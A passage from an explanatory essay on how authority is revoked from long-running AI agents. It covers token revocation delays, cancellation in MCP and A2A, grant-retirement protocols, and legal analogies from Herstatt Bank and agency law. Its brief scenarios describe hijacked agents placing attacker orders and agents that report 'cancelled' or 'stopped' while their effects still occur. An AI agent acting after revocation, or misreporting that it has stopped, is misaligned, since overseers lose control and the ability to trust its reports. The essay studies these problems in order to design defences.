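Measurements of how long a revoked token keeps working are hard to find. One comes from *Revoke token sometimes takes 2mins*, an undated post on the user forum of Apigee, a company that makes gateways for online services. A developer revoked a token and received confirmation, but the gateway kept accepting the token for another 140 to 160 seconds. The developer had tried this only a few times, so the figure shows only that such delays occur.

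Microsoft has built a faster channel called continuous access evaluation, or CAE. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, and the services that rely on it send each other security changes as they happen. If an administrator revokes a user's access, Entra notifies those services, which then refuse the user's token even though it hasn't expired. The program must return to Entra, which prompts the user to sign in again. An agent working overnight would have to stop until the user was available to do so.

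Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives these figures:

| Change | Time until services enforce it |
|---|---|
| User moves outside the permitted network addresses | Immediate |
| Critical event, such as a disabled account or a password reset | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| Administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy updates |

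Microsoft says that without continuous access evaluation (CAE), a service such as Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to detect that an administrator has deleted an account.

Where faster revocation is available, Microsoft extends the token's lifetime from a default of one hour to as much as 28 hours. It argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, and reports that its experiments with shorter lifetimes made services less reliable without removing the risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. During a four-hour job, an agent with hourly tokens must renew its access three times, and the authorisation server can refuse each time. A 28-hour token needs no renewal during the job, so stopping the agent depends on the revocation message getting through. Liu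 and colleagues' test with disconnected gateways showed what can happen when that message doesn't arrive.

Agents also get less protection than people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers identities that belong to software. The feature applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its own services, and excludes identities that Microsoft manages for the customer. It responds only when an administrator disables or deletes the identity, or when Microsoft detects a high risk. An outside purchasing platform would not be notified of any of these events.

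Even where CAE applies, some sessions continue after a user loses access. When several people are editing an Office document together, a user whose access is removed by a policy change may still be able to use the document until they close it or the application.

### Acceptance or effect

People disagree about whether the order that the platform accepted at 13:58 should still go through at 14:03. One view is that authority at acceptance should be enough, mainly because suppliers need certainty. A supplier that hears at 13:58 that the platform has accepted an order may start packing and turn other buyers away. It can't see the wholesaler's token or find out when it expires. If the platform could cancel the order at 14:03, a careful supplier would do nothing until then, and acceptance would be of little use. Finishing accepted work also avoids half-completed batches. And when the agent placed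 the order, the wholesaler already knew when the token would expire.

The opposing view is that authority must be valid when an action takes effect, because a revocation may mean something has gone wrong. If the wholesaler revoked access at 14:01 because an attacker had hijacked the agent, the queue may be full of the attacker's orders. Completing them would cause the loss the wholesaler was trying to prevent. Checking authority again before completing each order takes milliseconds and could avoid the days needed to return a lorryload of goods.

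Watson's rule forbids a service from accepting an expired token, but it doesn't cover a queue that no longer checks the token, because such a queue isn't accepting one.

The two views differ most over orders that nobody outside the platform has seen, where the second view is clearly stronger. If the supplier hasn't heard about a queued order, the platform can check again and drop it without harming anyone. Once the platform has told the supplier, there is a good case for honouring the order and letting the wholesaler and the platform settle the loss between them. This fits Zhou and Zhang's view that a revocation's effect should depend on the operation's progress. However, an attacker could exploit this rule by ordering from a supplier they control, which would then claim to have relied on the order.

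### Different windows for expiry and emergency

As with the half-arranged trip, the reason for the lapse matters, and an emergency revocation suggests that the agent itself may be dangerous. The windows for the wholesaler's agent could reflect this:

| | Expected expiry | Emergency revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Late requests | A few seconds, for requests sent before expiry | None |
| Accepted work | Up to two minutes to finish | Finish only what suppliers already know about |
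| Closing actions | The agent has ten minutes, under a separate token | A person or another program takes over |

To choose the right column, the platform has to identify which kind of lapse occurred. A standard OAuth revocation request contains the token and an optional hint about its type, but no reason. The same request could be sent because the job finished early or because an attacker has taken control. Until the standard includes a reason, a cautious platform should treat every revocation as an emergency. Microsoft's events are more useful here because they separate a high-risk alert from a routine password change.

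An emergency may also affect more than one token. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a single request that a security tool could send to have all of a user's tokens revoked. The draft expired in August 2026 and is not a formal standard.

Cutting the window to zero can also be unsafe. Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods* warns that if an operator forces an immediate deletion, Kubernetes removes its record of the pod without waiting for confirmation that the programs have stopped, and they may keep running indefinitely. This would be especially dangerous with a hijacked agent, because the operator would believe it was gone. It is safer to block the agent's credential first and keep the record until someone has confirmed that the process has ended.

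### The price of a window

The most a principal can lose during a window is roughly its length multiplied by the rate and value of the actions it still allows:

exposure = *L* × *r* × *v*

Suppose the wholesaler's agent can release six reservations a minute and each mistaken release costs $5 to fix. A hijacked agent would not keep to the restocking list, so suppose it places 60 orders a minute at $500 each.

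| Window | *L* | *r* | *v* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late requests | 15 minutes | 5 a minute | $80 | $6,000 |
| Accepted work | 2 minutes | 5 a minute | $80 | $800 |
| Closing actions | 10 minutes | 6 a minute | $5 | $300 |
| Hijacked agent during a 15-minute revocation delay | 15 minutes | 60 a minute | $500 | $450,000 |

The ten-minute window for closing actions exposes the wholesaler to less risk than the two-minute window for accepted work, so what a window allows can matter more than how long it lasts. The wholesaler can't shorten delays in someone else's service, but it can limit the agent's spending. The restocking job spends about $6,000 every 15 minutes, so a cap of $7,000 in any 15 minutes should rarely interrupt it. The same cap would cut the hijacked agent's $450,000 in spending by more than 98%.

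*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, which multiplies time by the weighted number of permissions an agent holds but doesn't currently need. In replays of 12 short simulated workflows, agents that received each permission on first use and kept it to the end averaged 13 unneeded permission-steps per workflow (one permission-step is one permission held for one step). The total was zero when each permission ended with its step, but that follows from the design, because each step's requirements were known in advance. In a separate test with a small model, an unwanted second e-mail went out in all nine attacked runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three where permissions ended with each step.

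Suppliers bear the risk of having no grace window. Suppose at 14:00 the agent has 40 unconfirmed reservations, covering $3,200 of goods, and suppliers hold goods for two hours. Without a grace window, those goods stay off sale until their holds run out, possibly until almost 16:00. With a ten-minute window for closing actions, the agent can release them all in under seven minutes. The wholesaler accepts up to $300 of risk so that its suppliers can put the goods back on sale sooner.

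## A cancelled task with work still queued elsewhere

The wholesaler's orders all went through one platform, which could recheck each one. An agent that hands work to other agents and services has no single checkpoint. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which someone stops an agent and sees every sign that it has stopped, yet its work can still take effect at another provider.

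For example, a company's sales department gives an agent a grant of authority to arrange a product launch. The agent asks a venue to hold a $9,000 hall until 18:00, then queues a message asking the company's purchasing agent to confirm the hall. A different provider runs the queue. The purchasing agent works for several departments and has a separate grant from the training department.

| Time | Event |
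|---|---|
| 15:58 | The venue sets the hall aside |
| 15:59 | The queue accepts the message |
| 16:00:00 | The sales manager cancels the task, and the service running it acknowledges the cancellation |
| 16:00:01 | The authorisation server revokes the sales agent's token |
| 16:00:02 | The sales agent's process exits |
| 16:20 | The purchasing agent reads the message and confirms the hall |

By 16:00:02, the sales manager has received three pieces of accurate, reassuring news. About twenty minutes later, the company buys a hall for a launch it has already cancelled.

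### Why three true observations are not enough

The acknowledgement came from the service that ran the sales agent's task. It shows that this service received the cancellation request and perhaps changed the task's status. A different provider runs the queue, and nobody asked that provider to cancel anything.

Revoking the sales agent's token leaves a similar gap, even when the revocation reaches every service at once. The purchasing agent has its own credential, which it received before the revocation, and the venue may check only that credential. Revocation also may not stop work already accepted, such as the wholesaler's queued orders.

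Developers use durable queues so that work survives when the program that sent it crashes. The queue handles a deliberate stop the same way as a crash, so unwanted work from a cancelled task stays queued even after the process exits.

The three observations all concern the sales agent, so even together they don't cover the queue, the purchasing agent or the venue. The company could also shut down the purchasing agent, but that would stop the training department's work. If the company leaves the purchasing agent running and the venue checks only that the agent has some valid grant, the sales order could go through on the training department's authority.

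### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

Current agent standards don't offer the sales manager a stronger acknowledgement. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can answer a slow tool call with a task ID, and the client then checks the task's status from time to time. Under MCP's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but need not stop the work. The task may still show "working" afterwards and may end as "completed".

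The client may delete its records of the task and stop checking its status as soon as it requests cancellation. A client that does this won't find out that the work finished. A client that checks much later may not find out either, because the server may delete a task after its stated lifetime.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, tasks first appeared in MCP's November 2025 specification, and the Tasks extension belongs to the July 2026 one. An earlier rule, in Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, required a server to mark the task as cancelled but only recommended that it try to stop the work. The current rule guarantees less, but it is less misleading, because under the earlier one a task could be marked as cancelled while its work continued.

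Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent delegate a task to another, often at a different company. When a client asks to cancel a task, the A2A server tries to cancel it but doesn't guarantee success. The server may refuse if the task has already finished or can't be cancelled at that stage.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the standard treats the remote agent as opaque. The client sees a task ID and a series of states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan, so it can't see which other services the agent has called. "Canceled" is a final state, and sending another message to a canceled task produces an error. A client that wants to ask what the agent had already sent to other services would have to open a new task.

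Agno's developer reference page *Cancel Agent Task* warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found in tests of agent frameworks that effects could still occur after the software had reported a stop.

The weak promise is defensible because a server can't recall work that another provider has already accepted. Many servers couldn't meet a standard that required them to guarantee a complete stop. But a person who sees "cancelled" in an application can take it to mean that nothing more will happen, so "cancellation requested" would be more accurate.

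### Retiring a grant at several providers

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish a firmer condition, *root-scoped quiescence*. They call a grant from which other permissions derive a *root*, so the sales department's grant is one root and the training department's is another. Under root-scoped quiescence, a retired root can no longer cause a new effect at any of the listed services, and every relevant effect that a service accepted beforehand is on record. Work under other roots may continue.

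Their protocol reaches this state in five steps:

1. A ledger of grants makes the *cut*. In one transaction it retires the current version of the sales grant and freezes two lists: the services and channels that work under the grant can reach, and the messages that agents have already sent under it.
2. The system identifies everything that depends on the retired grant, including tasks, credentials, timers and reservations.
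3. Each enforcing service verifies the cut and installs a *barrier* in its own log. From then on, it refuses any request that relies on the retired grant.
4. Each service signs a statement of what it accepted before the barrier and what became of each task and message.
5. A separate checker combines the statements and gives a verdict.

The cut and the barrier serve different purposes. After the cut, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge a permission under the sales grant. But the purchasing agent already has its permission, and the venue hasn't yet received notice of the cut.

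Suppose the ledger makes the cut at 16:00:00 and the venue installs its barrier at 16:00:04. If the purchasing agent confirms the hall at 16:00:02, the venue accepts the order and, once the barrier is in place, issues a receipt that names the order, the grant behind it, and the positions of the order and the barrier in the venue's log. If the agent confirms at 16:20, the venue refuses.

For a cut *c*, a service's barrier *b* and any effect *k* that the service accepted under the retired grant, the protocol requires

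*c* before *b*, and *k* before *b*.

It allows *k* to come after *c*. The hall order at 16:00:02 came after the cut and is still acceptable, as long as the venue accounts for it. Since *k* and *b* are in the same log, nobody has to compare two companies' clocks.

### Messages between two empty inboxes

The services' separate reports can all be true and still miss a message. The purchasing agent might report at 16:00:05 that it has received nothing from sales. A moment later, the queue delivers the message and reports that it is empty. Both reports are correct, but the order is on its way. Designers of distributed systems had the same problem when they tried to determine whether a computation spread over several machines had finished.

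The protocol therefore gives every message between services a unique identifier. Each message needs one record of being sent, dated before the cut, and exactly one record of how it ended. It may have ended in one of three ways:

- The receiver accepted it into a task that the receiver's own statement covers.
- A barrier refused it.
- It expired under a deadline that the service enforces.

Let *F* be the messages on the list that the ledger froze at the cut, *S* the messages that services report sending, and *E* the messages with a recorded end. The checker requires

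*S* = *F* = *E*.

It compares identifiers because the totals can match even when a message is unaccounted for. If the sales agent sent messages 41 and 42, and the records list message 42 as ending twice, both totals are two, but nothing shows how message 41 ended.

### The three verdicts

The checker returns *quiescent* only if the evidence is complete and every item is closed. It returns *not quiescent* if it knows of something still open, and this takes priority even when other evidence is missing. Otherwise, missing or conflicting evidence makes the verdict *indeterminate*. For the hall, assuming that all the other records are in order, the verdicts would be:

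| Evidence | Verdict | State of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| The venue accepted the order before its barrier and issued a receipt | Quiescent | Booked |
| The venue refused the order after its barrier, and the purchasing agent closed the job | Quiescent | Not booked |
| The queue reports that it still holds the message | Not quiescent | Not booked so far |
| The venue has no barrier and can't report on the order | Indeterminate | Unknown |

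In the first row, "quiescent" means that the sales grant can't cause any further purchases. The sales manager may take it to mean that the company has bought nothing, so the manager needs to see the receipts as well as the verdict.

The protocol forbids software from changing a verdict of "indeterminate" to "quiescent" after a timeout, a number of retries or a majority vote. This prevents false reassurance, but if the queue's provider never answers, the company may never get its certificate. The company can then escalate the matter or isolate the provider, but it has to do so without knowing whether any work remains.

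An expiring hold can help if the venue reliably refuses to confirm it after 18:00 and everyone allows for differences between clocks. Its expiry can then count as evidence that queued work can no longer confirm that reservation. The sales manager would get an answer, but only after waiting two hours.

### Work with a second valid grant

Stopping everything the purchasing agent does would be simpler, but much of its work has nothing to do with sales. Some jobs may also have the support of both departments. To separate these cases, Zhu and Wang record every smallest set of grants that would be sufficient for a job, and which of those sets the job is actually using. Four jobs might look like this:

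| Job | Sufficient grants | Set in use | After the sales grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the hall for the launch | Sales | Sales | Must stop |
| Update a list of venue prices | Either sales or training | Sales | May continue under training |
| Book a joint staff party | Sales and training together | Both | Must stop |
| Book a classroom | Training | Training | Continues unchanged |

The price list continues only if the system *rebinds* the job, which means making a fresh authorisation decision under the training department's current grant and switching the job to it in a single operation. The job must stay exactly the same, with no wider effects than before. A single-use receipt records the switch, and any jobs that the first one created also need to be covered explicitly.

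These conditions stop an agent from passing off sales work as training work. Changing the department's name on the hall order wouldn't help, because the training grant was never enough for that order. The purchasing agent also couldn't book the staff party with only half the approval it needs.

The arrangement depends on detailed records. If nobody recorded which grant the price list was using, the system has to treat the dependency as unknown and return an indeterminate verdict. Many companies probably don't keep such detailed records for their agents.

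### VERA: which agents keep their authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, deal with a related question: when someone withdraws one delegation, which agents should lose their authority? They draw the delegations as a graph *G*, in which each arrow, or *edge*, runs from the party that delegates to the agent that receives the permission. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Withdrawing an edge *e* should then remove

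*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which is the set of agents that someone could reach before the withdrawal and can't reach after it.

Suppose the sales and training departments both authorise the purchasing agent to arrange deliveries, and it delegates some of them to a courier firm's agent. If sales withdraws, both agents still have a path from training, so *T* is empty and neither loses authority. A system that revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn edge would cut off both agents and stop training's deliveries.

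A system can also revoke too little. If only sales had authorised the purchasing agent, the courier's agent should lose its authority too, but a system that revokes only within its own company would leave that authority in place.

Checking withdrawals one at a time can also miss agents that they remove together. If only sales or only training withdraws, no agent is removed, because the other path remains, but if both withdraw, both agents are removed. In 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. This matters most in an emergency, when a company may revoke many permissions at once.

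Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph. VERA kept the shared agent's authority in all 320 selected cases where another path remained. Revoking everything downstream never did, and it gave exactly the right result in only 35.7% of all withdrawals. Revoking only within one company was right in 49.0%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed a company boundary.

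VERA's perfect score is unsurprising, since correctness was judged by its own definition. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers ran only 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each. Thirteen of those 25 contained an agent with more than one source of authority, which is more informative than the score. Of 47 graphs taken from outside applications, 31 had a step with more than one predecessor, although these graphs show program flow, not who authorised whom. Shared agents therefore seem common enough to plan for.

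With VERA, the courier firm could check a revocation from signed records without asking a central service. The check took about 230 milliseconds for a graph of 1,000 agents, and the firm would run it once per revocation rather than for every action.

After the launch is cancelled, VERA would let the purchasing agent keep working for the training department, but it doesn't track the order already in the queue. It also doesn't cover how revocations are delivered, or any job that needs two approvals together, such as the staff party. Zhu and Wang's protocol covers the queued order and the joint approval but requires much more evidence from every provider. The two designs fit together fairly well, with VERA determining who may continue and the protocol establishing whether old work can still arrive.

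### Seventeen cases without a live provider

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with a program that ran entirely on local files. A separate worker process played the part of the remote agent, and its "effects" were harmless records. Seven of the 17 cases examined what happens to a late effect. In each, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then presented the effect anyway:

| Measures taken | Cases | Late effect |
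|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process holding outdated records | 1 | Refused |

In the first three rows, the worker had scheduled the effect before the measures differed, so the comparison isolates the barrier as the reason for the refusal. This supports the view that neither an acknowledgement nor a central record is enough.

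The other ten cases covered the accounting. The checker marked two with missing evidence as indeterminate and two with work still open as not quiescent. In another case, the service accepted one effect before the cut and one between the cut and the barrier, and the checker required a receipt for each. A job that moved to a second grant had to use the current version of that grant.

All 17 cases matched the outcomes the researchers had registered. A separately written checker agreed on all 17, then rejected all 44 records the researchers had altered. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints after each alteration, so the checker couldn't rely on finding a broken one. It had to detect errors in the records' contents, such as a frozen list that included a message supposedly sent after the cut.

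The tests are good evidence that the program follows its design. They used no live providers, so they don't show that a real venue, queue or A2A server can supply the necessary statements. They also don't measure how long a company would wait for a certificate across several firms.

The broader claim rests on a proof that, if nine assumptions hold, the checker can't issue a certificate while the retired grant can still cause a new effect at a listed service. One assumption is that the frozen list includes every service that work under the grant can reach. If the sales agent had also booked a caterer through a website missing from the list, the certificate could be valid and the caterer could still turn up.

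### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate doesn't undo anything. If the venue accepted the order before its barrier, the company has a hall booked until someone cancels it, and cancelling needs its own authorisation, as it did for the half-booked trip. If the venue refused the order, the barrier stops the reservation from becoming a booking under the sales grant, but the venue may still keep the hall off sale until 18:00.

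A certificate also doesn't establish that the business task is complete. The sales agent may have booked a speaker and sent half of the invitations before it lost its authority. Every service could account for these actions correctly while 200 guests still expected a launch. Someone has to notify the guests separately, because the protocol doesn't cover that.

Some providers also can't contribute to a certificate. Suppose a booking service has no barrier, no reliable way to ask about outstanding work, and no enforced expiry. It might have nothing left to do, or it might confirm the hall in an hour. The company sees the same evidence in both cases, so any method that declares the first safe will also declare the second safe. Zhu and Wang conclude that the only sound verdict is "indeterminate".

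That limit probably applies to many agent services today. Neither MCP nor A2A requires the evidence the protocol needs, so a provider that offers only standard cancellation would leave the company with an indeterminate verdict. Providers could start to improve this by letting a principal block one grant and then list the orders accepted under it.

### The order that reaches the venue

At 16:20 the venue receives an order in the proper form from a purchasing agent it may have dealt with before. It has no reason to suspect that the launch has been cancelled, so it confirms the hall, turns away another customer and arranges staff for the day.

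The sales manager isn't expecting a confirmation and may first learn of the hall booking from an invoice. If the venue allows free cancellation until 20:00 and the invoice arrives the next morning, it is too late to cancel for free. If the company disputes the order and refuses to pay, the venue is left with an empty hall and staff it doesn't need.

The manager could prevent this by calling the venue at 16:00, because the manager still has the authority to cancel even though the agent doesn't. But the manager has to know which venue to call. If the only list of reservations was in the sales agent's memory, that list may have been lost when the process exited at 16:00:02. The company should therefore keep a record of every outside party the agent contacts, and store it where stopping the agent won't erase it.

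## Herstatt Bank and unpaid cheques: how law divides the loss

If the company refuses to pay for a hall that its agent booked after the sales manager cancelled the launch, the law has to decide who bears the loss. Banks faced a similar question on 26 June 1974, when the German banking supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt while its currency trades were still in progress. Norman (2015) writes in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* that Herstatt was only Germany's 35th largest bank, but its failure disrupted payments across several financial centres.

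In a trade of Deutschmarks for dollars, Herstatt's counterparty paid marks in Germany and Herstatt paid dollars in New York, where the business day started hours later. The authorities closed the bank at 15:30 German time, which was 10:30 in New York (Galati, 2002, *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank*). By then some counterparties had irrevocably paid their marks. Herstatt's New York bank, Chase Manhattan, stopped all dollar payments from Herstatt's account, leaving those counterparties with unsecured claims against the failed bank.

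Galati puts the trades awaiting settlement at about $200 million. One London bank, Hill Samuel, lost £9.5 million, as The Spectator (1974) reported a month later. Koleva (2011), in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, gives a much higher figure of some $620 million, without a breakdown. That figure may include amounts other than half-finished trades, so the central bankers' estimate of $200 million is safer.

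Members of the German parliament asked why the supervisor had not waited until a Sunday to close Herstatt. The government replied, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Zusammenbruch des Bankhauses I. D. Herstatt* (1974), that rescue talks had failed that afternoon and that any delay would have let customers entrust more money to an insolvent bank and let some creditors get out ahead of others. It added, correctly, that closing a bank interrupts pending business at any hour. But the hour affects how many trades are left half finished, and Herstatt closed at mid-morning in New York, when many were.

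### Six minutes before the money left

One of the resulting lawsuits turned on exactly when a payment becomes final. Delbrueck, another German bank, owed Herstatt dollars and had told its own New York bank, Manufacturers Hanover, to pay them. Judge Moore (1979), in *Delbrueck & Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Company*, set out the times:

| New York time, 26 June | Event |
|---|---|
| The day before | Delbrueck orders $12.5 million paid to Herstatt's account at Chase |
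| 10:30 | The authorities close Herstatt |
| 11:30 | Delbrueck asks its bank to stop a different payment, of $10 million, due on 27 June |
| 11:36 and 11:37 | Manufacturers releases the $12.5 million in two payments |
| About 12:00 | Delbrueck tries to stop or recall the $12.5 million |
| About 21:00 | Chase formally credits Herstatt's account |

Delbrueck argued that it could revoke the payments until 21:00. The court put the commit point at release and called the evening entry bookkeeping. The New York banks had built their electronic payment system to replace cashier's cheques, which nobody can revoke after delivery, and they had always treated released payments as final.

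The judge took the 11:30 message as a sign that Delbrueck believed the $12.5 million had already gone, but by the court's own times the money left six minutes later. Delbrueck might have saved it by asking for both payments to be stopped. An agent's principal can easily make the same mistake of assuming a payment has gone when it can still be stopped.

Delbrueck also argued that Chase could no longer receive money for Herstatt, since Herstatt's insolvency had ended Chase's authority as its agent. The court disagreed because a principal's insolvency ends an agent's authority only for transactions that the agent should infer the principal no longer wants, and Herstatt still wanted to be paid. Chase could therefore keep collecting money for Herstatt while refusing to pay any out. This looks like a grace window for closing actions, except that Delbrueck bore the loss.

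### A right to take payments back

After the failure, New York banks held back payments until they knew the matching money had arrived. Galati reports that the gross value moving through the city's main system fell by an estimated 60% over three days. To restart it, the New York Clearing House, which ran the system, announced on 1 July that a bank could release a payment and still recall it until 10:00 the next business morning.

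Banks seldom used this right. In early July, an official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told other central bankers that banks were recalling only two or three payments a day. But every recipient now had to wait until the next day to be sure of its money. Norman found complaints from London throughout July. The bank Schroders needed half a day to raise six-month deposits, which had previously taken it five minutes. London's main banks asked New York to abolish the right of recall, and it did so in November.

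The complaints don't separate the effect of the recall right from the general fear of another failure, but they suggest that even a rarely used right to undo can burden everyone who has to allow for it. The wholesaler's suppliers would face the same uncertainty if the platform could cancel orders it had already accepted.

### Payment versus payment

The lasting solution was *payment-versus-payment* settlement, in which the final payment of one currency happens if and only if the final payment of the other does. The result is all-or-nothing, as in two-phase commit, but the banks get it by holding accounts with one institution that moves both currencies.

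The largest such institution is CLS Bank, which opened in September 2002. Galati describes its original daily routine, in Central European Time:

1. Members submit their trades, normally by midnight.
2. At 06:30, CLS sends each member a schedule of the net amounts it must pay in.
3. Members pay those amounts between 07:00 and 12:00, with strict hourly deadlines.
4. CLS settles each trade on its own books, debiting and crediting both members at the same moment.

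Suppose a bank is selling €9 million for $10 million and its counterparty fails before paying the dollars. The trade doesn't settle, so the bank keeps its euros. It still has to buy the dollars elsewhere, and if they have become 2% more expensive, that costs it another €180,000. Under the old method, it could have lost the whole €9 million.

Half a century after Herstatt, most currency trading still settles in other ways. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, surveyed dealers in April 2025 and published the results in *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026). Of more than $14 trillion settled on an average day, the shares were:

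| Method | Share | Protection against paying and not being paid |
|---|---|---|
| Payment versus payment | 36% | Full |
| Between parts of one banking group | 35% | Partial |
| Netting, where two banks offset their trades and pay the difference | 15% | Partial |
| Accounts where the dealer controls the timing | 3% | Partial |
| Two separate payments in full | 10% | None |

The trades in the last row total more than $1.4 trillion a day. About a quarter of that could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system, and some of those trades probably missed the day's cut-off. For the rest, the most common obstacle was that the counterparty had no access to such a system. Others involved a currency or a type of trade that the systems don't accept, such as trades with same-day settlement.

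Excluding payments within banking groups, the unprotected share fell from 32% in 2006 to 15% in 2025. Netting rose from 12% to 23%, while payment versus payment rose only from 54% to 56%, so banks reduced the danger mainly by having less money in transit. An agent can also keep less money in transit by paying a deposit for each part of a trip and the balance only when the trip is complete, which doesn't require the airline and the hotel to join a shared system.

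### Orders that survive an insolvency

Payment versus payment also needs support from insolvency law. If a liquidator could cancel one half of a completed trade, the other party would again have paid without receiving the currency it was owed. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 addresses this for payment and securities systems that member states have designated.

Under the directive, a payment order that entered the system before insolvency proceedings opened binds the liquidator. An order that entered afterwards binds the liquidator only if the system carries it out on the same business day and the operator can prove that it neither knew nor should have known of the proceedings when the order became irrevocable under the system's rules.

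Suppose proceedings against a paying bank open at 15:30, the operator learns of them at 16:00, and orders become irrevocable one minute after entry:

| Order | Does the directive protect it? |
|---|---|
| Entered at 15:29, carried out at 15:45 | Yes |
| Entered at 15:40, carried out the same day | Yes, if the operator proves that it had no reason to know by 15:41 |
| Entered at 15:40, carried out the next business day | No |
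| Entered at 16:10 | No |

The second row is a grace window that ends when the operator finds out, rather than at a set time. Because the operator bears the burden of proof, it gains nothing by ignoring its messages. By the same standard, a company whose gateways kept accepting calls after losing their connection to the revocation service would have to show that it couldn't reasonably have noticed the broken link.

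The directive protects payments by making them final, which lets the recipient keep the money, but only payment versus payment ensures that the payer gets something for it. The counterparties that paid marks to Herstatt were in trouble because their payments were final and they had received nothing in return.

### Ten days after a death

American law has a grace window with a fixed length. A cheque is an instruction to a bank, and the customer who wrote it may die before the bank pays. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-405* is one state's version of a rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states adopt. It has two parts:

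- The customer's death doesn't end the bank's authority to pay until the bank knows of it and has had a reasonable opportunity to act.
- Even when it knows, the bank may pay cheques for ten days after the date of death, if the customer drew them on or before that date. Anyone claiming an interest in the account can end this by ordering the bank to stop payment.

For example, a customer writes a $900 cheque to a roofer on 1 March and dies on 3 March:

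| What happens | May the bank pay? |
|---|---|
| The roofer presents the cheque on 10 March, and the bank knows of the death | Yes |
| The same, but the customer's daughter has claimed an interest and ordered a stop | No |
| The roofer presents it on 20 March, and the bank has not heard of the death | Yes |
| The roofer presents it on 20 March, and the bank has known for a week | No; the roofer has to claim against the estate |

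The official comment, which the D.C. Council and the Hawaii State Legislature both publish with their versions, gives practical reasons. Banks can't keep track of every customer's death. The reasons for the ten-day window are that these cheques normally pay a debt, that there is almost never a reason to refuse them, and that paying them spares the holder a claim in probate.

This reasoning supports letting an agent's payment to the roofer go through after the agent's authority lapses, because the roof is finished, but it doesn't support letting the agent hire a second roofer. It also suits a customer's death better than a change of mind, and a living customer who regrets a cheque can order the bank to stop it.

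The window can also benefit the bank itself. In *Cirar v. Bank of Hartshorne* (Oklahoma, 1977), the disputed cheques were payable to the bank. The court held that the ten-day rule still applied, and that knowing of the death did not make the bank liable unless someone claiming an interest had ordered it to stop payment. A grieving family may not think to do this within ten days. A platform that copied this rule for agents should exclude payments to itself.

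### Apparent authority and notice

The hall falls under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. In the United States, the standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. It separates two kinds of authority:

- *Actual authority* depends on the agent. It exists if, when the agent acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has told it that the principal wants the action. A revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.
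- *Apparent authority* depends on the third party. It exists if the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority ends only when it is "no longer reasonable" for the third party to believe that the agent still has actual authority.

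If the purchasing agent were a human employee, the company would probably have to pay for the hall, because it had let that employee deal with venues and at 16:20 the venue had no reason to suspect that anything had changed. The venue wouldn't need to show that it had turned another customer away, though a separate rule, *estoppel*, does require that sort of harm. Under estoppel, someone who never presented the agent as theirs can still be liable if they knew that others believed it was and took no reasonable steps to correct them.

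Apparent authority requires that a third party's belief in the agent's authority come from the principal, so an agent can't create it just by claiming to have it. This protects principals from impostors. A forged mandate therefore shouldn't bind the person it names, but a genuine signed mandate is good evidence of what the principal told third parties.

Everything then depends on *notice*. The full Restatement counts people as having notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty they owe to someone else. Applied to the venue, the likely results are:

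| What had happened by 16:20 | Can the venue still rely on the agent? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has told the venue anything | Probably yes |
| The sales manager has e-mailed the venue's bookings address, but nobody has read it | Probably not |
| The agent's credential shows that it expired at 16:00 | Probably not, if venues normally read that field |
| The company has posted the revocation on a list that the venue could check but never does | Unclear; it depends on whether checking is normal in the trade |

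Expiry and revocation thus tend to put the loss on different parties. A counterparty that ignores an end time written into the credential takes the risk, but the principal bears most of the risk of a revocation until the counterparty learns of it.

The law also differs from commit-time authorisation in judging actual authority when the agent acts rather than when the effect occurs. The traveller's agent sent its car-hire request at 14:59:58, two seconds before its grant ended. If the firm had accepted at 15:00:02, it could fairly have argued that the request was the traveller's own from the moment the agent sent it. A technical check at the commit point would have refused the booking.

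Similar rules exist outside the United States. Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, part of a collection of principles of international commerce, bars a principal from denying authority that its own conduct led others to believe in. It bases this on good faith and the idea that people should not profit from contradicting themselves.

### When the agent is software

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, so a computer program doesn't qualify as an agent. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds agency law useful for identifying the problems AI agents create, but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems so fast and hard to interpret.

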